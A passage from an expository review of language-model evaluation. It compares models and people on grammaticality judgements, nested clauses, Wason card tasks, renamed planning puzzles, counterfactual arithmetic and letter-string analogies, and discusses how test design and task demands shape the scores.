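The two sentences in a pair share a message, so *P(m)* cancels and the grammatical sentence is *K*/*ε* times as probable as its partner. With invented values of 10 for *K* and 0.01 for *ε*, it is 1,000 times as probable. Unrelated sentences have different messages, so a flawed sentence whose message is 5,000 times as common would still be five times as probable as the correct sentence. GPT-2, for instance, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Even a model that had learned the grammar perfectly would be expected to show the overlap that Leivada and colleagues found. The results of tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese matched the account's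 predictions.

That answers the objection about the cut-off, but not the one about unequal tests. The paired comparison shows that rules of grammar shape the probabilities a model assigns, but not that the model can spot a faulty sentence without a correct version beside it, as a proofreader must. In proofreading, judging single sentences is the ability itself, not a task demand.

The 2024 reply also reports a fairer version of the single-sentence test. In the original, people saw an extra line telling them to press C for correct and N for not correct, but the models did not. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the full instructions, the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. Davinci3, an older model, lost its bias towards yes but still scored close to chance, so the original wording caused its bias but not all of its trouble with judging sentences.

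### Nested sentences and a reversed result

Reading a model's probabilities avoids one demand, but the model can still fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. In the clearest case, a few examples in the prompt reversed a comparison between people and models on nested clauses. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", in which "are" has to agree with "keys" and "holds" with "man". To test the inner verb, a tester gives the model the words up to "cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "holds" and "hold".

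The GPT-2 models that Lakretz and colleagues tested made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence lacked "near the cabinet". Adding that phrase pushed them below chance on the hardest pattern, in which the inner subject is singular and the nouns on either side are plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". People in an earlier experiment had stayed above chance. The researchers concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with that of humans. The conclusion seemed to apply well beyond GPT-2, because nearly all current language models are, like GPT-2, transformers.

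The people, however, had the advantage of 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, tested Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, and a smaller model trained on the same data. He put a few correct sentences in front of each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." None of them shared nouns or verbs with the test, and none used the hardest pattern. These are the error rates on that pattern:

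| Prompt | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Smaller model (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 91.8% | not reported |
| Two examples | 19.2% | 24.6% |
| Eight examples | 15.8% | 21.6% |

With either prompt, both models made fewer errors than the people did. When Lampinen nested the sentences one level deeper, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 38.7%, still lower than the human rate on the easier sentences.

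He then reanalysed the human data, which Lakretz had shared with him. He looked at how each of the 55 participants did the first time they met a given kind of error after the practice trials. On the hardest pattern they got 53.7% wrong, no better than guessing. They seemed to improve as they met the pattern again, but each person saw it only five times and the trend fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.063). The people's lead over the models may therefore have come partly from practice during the experiment.

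The comparison is still not exact, because the people looked for errors in Italian sentences, whereas the models chose English verbs. Lampinen's models were also much larger than GPT-2, so his results don't show that GPT-2 had the ability too. But Chinchilla failed without examples and succeeded with them, with nothing else changed, which refutes the claim that transformers can't handle these sentences.

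The reason Chinchilla did so badly without examples is less certain. Lampinen suggests that it was partly reproducing the careless grammar of the internet, much as nostalgebraist had argued about GPT-3. He searched the training text for sentences with a similar structure and read 50 of the 181 matches. Of the 43 that really were nested, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors. But copying errors at that rate would not make a model wrong 92% of the time. Many of the errors probably came from a general bias towards plural verbs, which Lakretz and colleagues had seen in all the English models of this type they tested.

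### When help starts to teach

The two example sentences that cut the error rate from 92% to 19% seem to have worked mainly by signalling that careful, grammatical sentences would follow, rather than by teaching the model the construction. When Lampinen used examples with no nested clauses, such as "The singers know that the violinist plays," Chinchilla still did much better than the people on the hardest pattern, although nested examples helped a little more. Simply telling the model to complete the sentences "carefully and with correct grammar" made little difference.

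The GPT-4 results in Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) are harder to interpret. Hardt gave models sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy" and asked "Who saw who?" With four levels of nesting, GPT-4 answered 19.5% correctly without examples and 84.5% with five. But the examples had the same structure as the test sentences, and Hardt notes that a model could find the answer by taking the two nouns just before the verb. He therefore also asked about the next verb out ("hit" in the sentence above), where this shortcut fails. At four levels, GPT-4's score rose from 0% without examples to 41% with five and 84% with 25, then fell to 69% with 30. This gradual improvement over many examples with the same structure as the test looks more like learning than like recognising what the tester wants.

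Some of the failures in the same study probably had nothing to do with syntax. Hardt counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly. Llama 3 8B scored 0.5% on the easiest sentences, such as "The teacher the student saw is happy." Naming the two people in a random order would be right about half the time, so its answers were more likely in the wrong form. Giving a model examples doesn't reliably help. On the most deeply nested sentences, five examples lowered the score of the larger Llama 3 70B from 45.5% to 9.5%.

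In the formula, help reveals an ability if it raises *u* or *d* without showing the model how to solve the item. A tester can check this by using examples that lack the feature under test, testing on items harder than the examples, and seeing whether the score rises sharply after one or two examples or gradually over dozens. None of these checks is conclusive, since a model might learn a simple rule from two examples. Applying them only to models would also be unfair, because people may learn something from 40 practice trials with feedback.

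### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Training in following instructions should raise *u*, and there is some direct evidence that it does. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) compared base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked the models about sentences, compared probabilities, and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to try to tell good sentences from bad ones. On syntax, the average score was 56.1% when they asked and 97% with the probe. Instruction training significantly improved the answers to questions about grammar but barely changed the probe's results, as we would expect if it raised *u* without changing *a*. He and colleagues suggest that the probe could serve as a ground truth for ability. That seems too strong a claim, because a probe can pick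 up information that the model never uses.

Many open-weight models still have trouble with the format. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) asked 19 of them which of two sentences followed standard Ukrainian. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped. Ten models picked the same position more than 95% of the time, whichever sentence was there. Another had the third-highest accuracy on these questions, yet chose the same sentence in both orders for fewer than one pair in five. Instruction training mattered more than size. A model with 12 billion parameters answered by position, while an instruction-trained model with 4 billion answered by content about two-thirds of the time.

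On subject-verb agreement, the 19 models averaged 95.1% when Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong forms, and 83.8% when they asked the models directly. On the vocative, the form a Ukrainian name takes when you address someone, the averages were 15.3% and 32.5%. Better instructions wouldn't fix these low scores, because the models usually gave the wrong form a higher probability. A model with extra training on Ukrainian text scored 95.0% on the vocative after an adjustment for sentence length, so the test can detect the ability. The other models' failure therefore seems to reflect a gap in what they had learned.

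*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that nearly all the models it tested scored higher when asked questions than when their probabilities were measured directly. It covers scalar inferences, such as concluding from "some guests left" that not all of them did. But the study counted every answer of "true" as correct, so a model that tends to agree, like the ones Dentella and colleagues tested, would have scored well on the questions without making the inference.

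Hu and Frank couldn't include closed commercial models, because their method needs access to the models' probabilities, but researchers can still compare how such models do on two kinds of question. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares judging whether answers are acceptable with listing all the acceptable answers, where models leave some out. Newer and larger open models did better at both, but the gap remained. The strongest commercial models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus, each nearly closed it on one of the two simplest kinds of item, but both kept a large gap on computer code. Part of that gap may not be due to task demands, since listing every acceptable answer requires finding the answers as well as recognising them. The pattern still fits Hu and Frank's explanation, because a strong model would have more resources left for handling an awkward format when the material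 is easy than when it is hard.

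## The same logic in realistic and abstract wording

Even when a test gives clear instructions and accepts any sensible form of answer, scores can still vary widely with what its questions are about. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, meaning that the subject of a problem changes reasoning accuracy while its logical form stays the same. They had studied such effects in people for decades before language models existed, often with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966.

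### Wason's four cards

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Only a card that pairs a D with a number other than 3 can break the rule. The D card might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 card might have a D on its back, so you have to turn over both. The F card can't break a rule about Ds. The 3 card can't break it either, because the rule allows any letter with a 3. Most people pick the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) that fewer than one person in ten chooses the right pair.

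Now suppose that the cards stand for customers in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. You need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, and the cards correspond exactly:

| Part of the rule | Letters and numbers | Drinkers and ages | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" part true | D | Beer | Yes |
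| "If" part false | F | Soda | No |
| "Then" part true | 3 | 25 | No |
| "Then" part false | 7 | 16 | Yes |

Far more people solve this version. Some psychologists think that humans evolved a special facility for catching people who break social rules. A simpler explanation is that everyone already knows a teenager with a beer is breaking the rule, whereas in the letters version people have to work out what would count as a violation. The two versions are also not perfectly matched, although the same cards solve both. In the letters version, people have to check whether a rule is true, while in the bar version they have to find who is breaking a rule that everyone accepts.

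### Three tasks on older models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effects in language models. They wrote new items so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and also gave the items to people. The models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2, all long since superseded.

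In the easiest task, people and models completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. Both did well, and the researchers detected no effect of content on the accuracy of either.

Content mattered more in syllogisms, where the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. Suppose all students read and some readers are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, and most people see this. If the second statement is instead that some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays either, but more people accept the argument because the conclusion is believable. In the new experiment, people and all five models were more accurate when a valid conclusion was believable or an invalid one was unbelievable.

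Realistic wording also made a substantial difference on the card task. People and models both did better on realistic rules, although for two of the five models the advantage narrowly missed statistical significance. Both had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than that. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The models generally did better than the people.

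A few solved examples in the prompt raised the models' accuracy slightly but didn't remove the content effects. Examples often help when a model has misread its task, so unclear instructions probably aren't the whole explanation. Some of the PaLM 2 models did about as well with made-up nouns as with realistic rules, so familiar content wasn't essential. Failing the letters version doesn't prove that a system can't reason, since academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such problems right in an earlier study.

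### Newer models on the card task

The effect persists in newer models. Abe and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 80 rules about what someone must or must not do and 80 descriptive rules that paired things arbitrarily. Every model did better on the "must" rules. These are the scores of the three strongest, all reasoning models, without examples:

| Model | "Must" rules | Descriptive rules |
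|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |

Some of this gap may come from the prompt. Solving Wason's puzzle requires knowing that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, but the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print doesn't give the equivalent information about its cards. Its rule is that a card with a spiral on one side has a primary colour on the other, and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The expected answer is the spiral and the green card. But the triangle might have a spiral on its back, which would break the rule because a triangle isn't a primary colour, so a reader who takes the prompt literally should turn over the triangle too.

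gpt-oss-120b chose the equivalent extra card on 8 of the 20 descriptive rules that contained no "not", and on none of the matching "must" rules. One of the "must" rules was "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door." Nobody needs to be told that one side of each card shows the weather and the other shows what the guard did. The realistic wording supplied a fact that the abstract wording left out, so the scores can't show how much of the gap is due to content alone.

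### When knowledge and premises conflict

A cleaner comparison keeps the wording the same and changes only whether the premises are true. You already know that windmills are bigger than toasters. But if Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, you have to reason step by step to conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin, Kim and colleagues argue in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) that people and models can answer either from what they know or by reasoning step by step, and that the two compete when the premises contradict what they know.

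In one experiment, models read statements that ranked real things, such as US states by population, in either the true order or the reverse. They then chose which of two items ranked higher, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the statements, even if the statements were false. When the models answered immediately, they did better with the true order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Accuracy on the reversed rankings rose in 98 of the 110 when the models could reason for longer.

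Russin and colleagues also interfered with each process separately in one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the part of its internal activity that encoded the familiar ranking worsened its answers from memory but not its reasoned answers. Disabling 32 components that picked out the relevant statements in the prompt had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two processes are separate in that model, at least for rankings. Longer reasoning may not fully remove the bias towards believable conclusions, though, because people still show it when they reason aloud and take their time.

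Believability also remains a practical problem when models judge syllogisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that scored each system by dividing its accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + *CE*), where *CE*, the content effect, measures how much believability sways the system's answers. Only a system with a content effect of zero kept its full accuracy as its score.

### Family relations in letters

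In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) replaced English words with letters in their *personal relation task*. Each prompt listed six people and who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child, and included a worked example, followed by a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" The model had to answer half of the questions with the person's name and the other half with a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)). In the abstract version, letters stood for the people and the relations, so that formula became x(k(h)).

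People's accuracy fell from 85.0% in English to 74.0% with letters, and five models' accuracy fell from 95.1% to 79.7%. The size of the drop did not differ reliably between the two groups (*p* = 0.852).

The averages are not quite comparable, because the models also answered questions with up to five relations, while the 32 people in the analysis answered only questions with two. The paper's detailed results also imply a bigger fall for people, from 86.7% to 67.2%. On the same two-relation questions, the models fell from 97.1% to 88.9%. People lost more percentage points, but the statistical comparison used log odds, which fell by similar amounts, about 1.2 for people and 1.4 for models.

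Splitting the same results by type of answer shows that people and models had trouble with different things:

| Two-relation questions | People, English to letters | Models, English to letters |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person | 84.4% to 81.3% | 96.5% to 84.0% |
| Write the formula | 89.1% to 53.1% | 97.8% to 93.8% |

Using letters instead of English hardly affected people when they had to name someone, but made writing formulas much harder for them. The models showed the opposite pattern. Although each human figure is based on only 64 answers, this difference makes the similar overall drops weak evidence that people and models struggle with abstraction for the same reason. The letters also added a step to the formula questions. In English you can write the formula by rearranging the words of the question, but with letters you first have to look up what each one stands for.

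Using letters lowered accuracy more on longer questions. When Qwen2.5-32B had to follow five relations to name a person, it was right 89% of the time in English and 25% with letters. A version of the same model with reasoning training scored 94% in English and 78% with letters, which fits the finding that longer reasoning partly makes up for unfamiliar wording.

### Blocks with misleading names

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks with a hand that can hold only one at a time. The hand can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or unstack it. One renamed version calls these actions "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", in that order, and says that a block on top of another "craves" it. Renaming keeps every rule the same, while a counterfactual task changes one, such as the order of the alphabet.

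Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on puzzles with four blocks. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and about a third with the new ones. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, fell from 92% to 18%. Part of the drop may come from a change in how the prompts present the rules. The ordinary version explains them in plain sentences, while the renamed one lists what must be true before each action and what the action makes true or false.

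The choice of names also mattered. QwQ solved 48% of the puzzles when the actions were "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask", but only 5% when they were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". The gardening words have meanings that fit together and suggest the wrong rules. QwQ solved 65% when the names were random strings of letters, because it identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the names back.

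A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers that depends on the text before it. The researchers then recorded these numbers for each action name at intervals while QwQ reasoned, and compared them across 14 sets of names. As the reasoning went on, the representation of "attack" came to resemble those of the other names for picking up a block, and the different actions became easier to tell apart. The change levelled off after about 7,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words). QwQ seemed to be building a representation of what each action did, whatever its name.

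To test whether the model used that similarity, Kharlapenko and colleagues mixed late representations from solved puzzles into an early stretch of the model's reasoning on 100 other puzzles. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in three of eight settings. In a separate test, removing an action's own representation lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than removing a different action's.

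These gains are in the expected direction but small, and none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. The results also don't show that reasoning training creates the ability to build such representations, because QwQ's base model formed similar ones when it read QwQ's reasoning. The main difference may be that a reasoning model writes enough text for the representations to develop. Having them isn't enough for success either, since QwQ still failed about two-thirds of the puzzles. The intervention experiments covered only one model and one kind of puzzle.

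Stronger models lose much less from renaming. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 planning problems in a formal notation and replaced only the names, using random strings. This comes close to a true matched pair. The models solved this many:

| Model | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
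| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld, despite the random names. But it solved seven fewer problems among the kinds it often recognised and seven fewer among the kinds it never recognised, so recognition doesn't explain why renaming hurt its performance so little. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed problems, so it still needed less reasoning when the names were meaningful.

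### Three explanations and how to separate them

Realistic wording might help a model because its reasoning depends on familiar content, because the wording makes the task clearer, or because the model has memorized answers to common scenarios.

The drinking-age puzzle is famous, so stored answers could easily explain success on it, but they explain the other results poorly. Probably nobody has written down which cards to check for the rule that a guard must unlock a door when it's sunny, yet the best models were nearly perfect on rules like that. A model might have stored a general pattern for rules containing "must", but if the pattern works on new rules, it is hard to distinguish from an ability.

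Realistic wording can make a task clearer, as the missing explanation in the card prompt shows, but it doesn't always. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) gave models the same satellite-scheduling problems in English and in formal notation, each with one example. The models produced valid plans 10% of the time in English and 57% in the notation. These figures exclude attempts that yielded no plan, so they may not cover quite the same attempts, but the gap is large. Some reasoning models also do worse on everyday inference than on formal inference.

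The reversed rankings are the best evidence that content itself matters, because both versions were equally clear. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites further evidence from a study of models' internals, which found that models learn general reasoning mechanisms but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world. Still, saying that reasoning is "tied to" content is too strong if longer reasoning can overcome the effect. A model can also answer a question about a true ranking from memory, so its better performance on true rankings may not come from better reasoning.

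Telling the explanations apart requires changing clarity and familiarity separately. The three predict different results:

| Change to the test | Reasoning tied to familiar content | Realistic wording is clearer | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out the abstract task in full | Abstract score stays low | Abstract score catches up | Abstract score stays low |
| Use realistic rules that are new | Advantage remains | Advantage remains | Advantage disappears |

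Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, developed a method that could make the first of these changes. They had a language model restate problems in mathematics, logic and code without changing the meaning or the correct answer. Some versions set out intermediate goals, some recast the problem as another kind of task, and some removed the story to show the structure. Eight models then attempted every version under the same instructions.

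Counting a problem as solved if a model solved any version of it raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 83.6%. The higher figure is an upper bound because more versions give a model more chances to succeed, but extra chances don't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the original problems on its first attempt and 54.8% when it had six attempts at the same wording. It solved 60.3% when it had the original and five ordinary paraphrases, and 76.0% when it had the original and the structured rewrites.

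A fairer test required choosing one version of each problem in advance. On new problems, a selection method based on the earlier results raised accuracy by 11.0 points on the problems it selected for rewriting, about a fifth of the total. When a language model made the choice without those results, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on a similar share of problems. Much of the average gain came from the small Llama 3.1 8B, which improved by 31.2 points, while GPT-5-mini improved by 2.0.

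Removing the story helped most on questions about explanations and causes, although that comparison counted the best of up to three rewrites. Everyday detail can therefore make a problem harder. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare familiar with unfamiliar content at the same level of clarity, so we can't tell from their results how much of a content effect comes from unclear wording. To find out, a tester could apply their method to the card task by explaining what is on each side of the lettered cards, asking which ones might break the rule, and giving equally explicit instructions for a new realistic rule. If the scores then matched, the original gap would have come from the wording. If scores were still higher on the realistic version, neither clearer wording nor a stored answer to that scenario could explain the difference.

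## Altered versions of familiar problems and the controls that explain failure

Unlike the renamed planning puzzles, a counterfactual task changes a rule but keeps the general method. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 plus 36 is 61. In base 9, you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten, so the answer is 62. Memorised base-10 sums aren't enough to get this right, but a model with a general method of addition should do almost as well in base 9 as in base 10.

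Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks on this idea. They describe a task as a function that turns a question *x* into an answer under conditions *w*. An ordinary benchmark varies *x* and leaves *w* at its default, while a counterfactual task changes *w*. Besides arithmetic in other bases, their tasks included a programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

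A model might fail such a task only because it didn't understand the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added *comprehension checks*, easier questions whose answers also depend on the rule. For base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given one. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9, so a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10.

GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it and three other models from 2023 did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals, though still better than chance on most of the altered tasks. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because 8 and 16 are common in computing. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some general reasoning with procedures that suited only the usual conditions.

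That conclusion depends on the altered task being no harder than the original, and this is difficult to guarantee. For example, to find a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key, many musicians recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. This takes an extra step, so a lower score needn't mean that the musician, or the model, can work in only one key. Researchers can judge whether an alteration has made a problem harder by giving both versions to people, as they did in a long dispute about letter puzzles.

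### The alphabet in a new order

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this to study how people draw analogies.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string analogy puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. The puzzles involved six kinds of change: extending a sequence, changing its last letter to the next in the alphabet, changing its first letter to the previous one, deleting a repeated letter, replacing a wrong letter and sorting. Some had up to three added twists, such as a second string in reverse order. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, which would mean a score of about 64% on puzzles that half the students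 solved. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training on such problems.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss letter puzzles, so GPT-3 might have learned from examples. They told it to use a shuffled alphabet beginning *x y l k w b f z t* and increased the steps between letters from one place to two. The 121 students who took the same test did well throughout. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six puzzle types and did about as well as the students only on deleting and sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the puzzle.

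Hodel and West also checked whether GPT-3 could handle the shuffled alphabet at all. With one-place steps, it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every problem type except moving the first letter back. A model can lose most of its accuracy and still pass this check, so passing doesn't rule out trouble with the alphabet itself.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with about 260 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made up alphabets of symbols. These are the average scores across the normal and altered alphabets:

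| Twists | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On puzzles without twists, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed, especially to symbols. On puzzles with three twists, everyone did badly with every alphabet, so those puzzles are a poor test of the effect of changing it. GPT-3's scores on puzzles with one twist are misleadingly close to people's because its average leaves out the symbol alphabets, which people found hard at that level.

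Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension more directly by giving the models each alphabet and asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly at least 97% of the time. Suppose a puzzle needs two such lookups, one to recognise the step in the example and one to repeat it. Even at 97% accuracy on each, GPT-4 would solve 0.97 × 0.97, or 94%, of the puzzles if nothing else went wrong, but it solved less than half. This calculation assumes that recognising a step between two letters is as easy as naming a letter's neighbour.

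### Letting GPT-4 count

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) disputed that assumption. They argued that solving the problems requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet, which takes accurate counting, and that language models count badly. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, for gaps of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time. They used a later version of GPT-4 than Lewis and Mitchell had, but the two results are compatible, because a model can identify which letter follows *z* and still be unable to work out how far *z* is from *n*.

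Webb and colleagues then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles in the shuffled alphabet. Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat, but it still scored well below people. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people (*p* = 0.92). When they told the same code-running version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions.

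Nobody had told GPT-4 to write code or hinted that positions mattered. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because in an earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made up a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 did about as well with it as with the published one.

The errors in that earlier version also support the counting explanation. GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps. Ten of the two-place puzzles involved extending a sequence, and GPT-4 failed nine of them. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the step in the example and wrongly treated it as one place. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

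This is good evidence that GPT-4 could often work out what had changed in the example and make the same change elsewhere, once it had a reliable way to find positions. It isn't evidence that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles without code, and it is only weak evidence about GPT-3, the subject of the original claim.

But besides counting, the code also turned *b f z t → b f z n* into 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, replacing a strange alphabet with a familiar number pattern. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did this on its own. That is a fair defence of the system as a whole, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 succeeded because of the counting or the familiar numbers. A tester could separate the two by listing each letter's neighbours in words and giving the model no numbers.

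Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. They think a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, and doesn't need to know that *b* is its sixth letter. People managed without code, which is evidence against the claim that GPT-4 reasons about these puzzles as people do. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can't draw analogies, because a person looking at a printed alphabet can run a finger along it.

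Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by counting. Webb and colleagues' original study also used grids of digits in which the solver fills in the last entry. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's went from 71.5% to 77.1%. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap all nine times. When the missing entry is at the end of the grid, it is also the next thing in the text, and GPT-4 may have relied on that. If so, its method depended on the usual layout, as the critics suspected.

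*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested simple letter puzzles on 62 adults, 41 children and several models. It used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up list of symbols:

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |

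The study concludes that models can't carry the idea of an alphabet over to new symbols as children can. Claude 3.5 named neighbouring symbols about as well as neighbouring letters, so not knowing the order doesn't explain its drop in performance. But when the researchers tested one rule at a time, all the models could apply a rule such as "repeat the last letter" in any of the alphabets, though they had trouble with rules that depended on order, such as replacing a symbol with the one before it. That fits Webb and colleagues' view fairly well, since the models could draw the analogy when they didn't have to track an unfamiliar order.

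### The same puzzles in 2026

The strongest newer models have largely solved the puzzles that started the dispute. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 puzzles each in Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet:

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
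| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% on the two-place steps, and only GLM-5.3 scored lower. Long and colleagues don't mention giving the models a tool for running code, so the models presumably kept track of the letters in their own reasoning. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the puzzles with one-place steps even at its lowest reasoning setting. The results don't show how well the models would do with other alphabets, because Long and colleagues used only one, which had been public for years.

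Some of the remaining failures may come from the scoring. On two-place puzzles about replacing a wrong letter, Qwen scored 3% and GLM 7%. In Webb and colleagues' earlier version, GPT-4 with code had failed all ten puzzles of that kind, but each of its answers followed another valid rule. A sorting puzzle shows how this can happen. In the shuffled alphabet, *x k l y w → x y l k w* could mean either sorting the letters or swapping the second and fourth. For *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*, but only the sorted answer counts as correct.

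### Alice's brother and his sisters

Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) call this the "Alice in Wonderland" problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters, so the method stayed the same, and ran each version at least 30 times.

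Among models without reasoning training, GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Most others scored well below 40%, and several never got the answer right. Results varied widely around these averages. GPT-4 was almost always right with one set of numbers and almost always wrong with another, and telling it to think carefully didn't remove the difference.

The models could have had trouble with the wording, the family relations or the arithmetic. To rule these out, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question:

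| Question | Answer in the example above | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | 4 | Basic family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | 6 | Choosing and doing a sum |
| How many girls are there in total? | 3 | Counting Alice as a girl |

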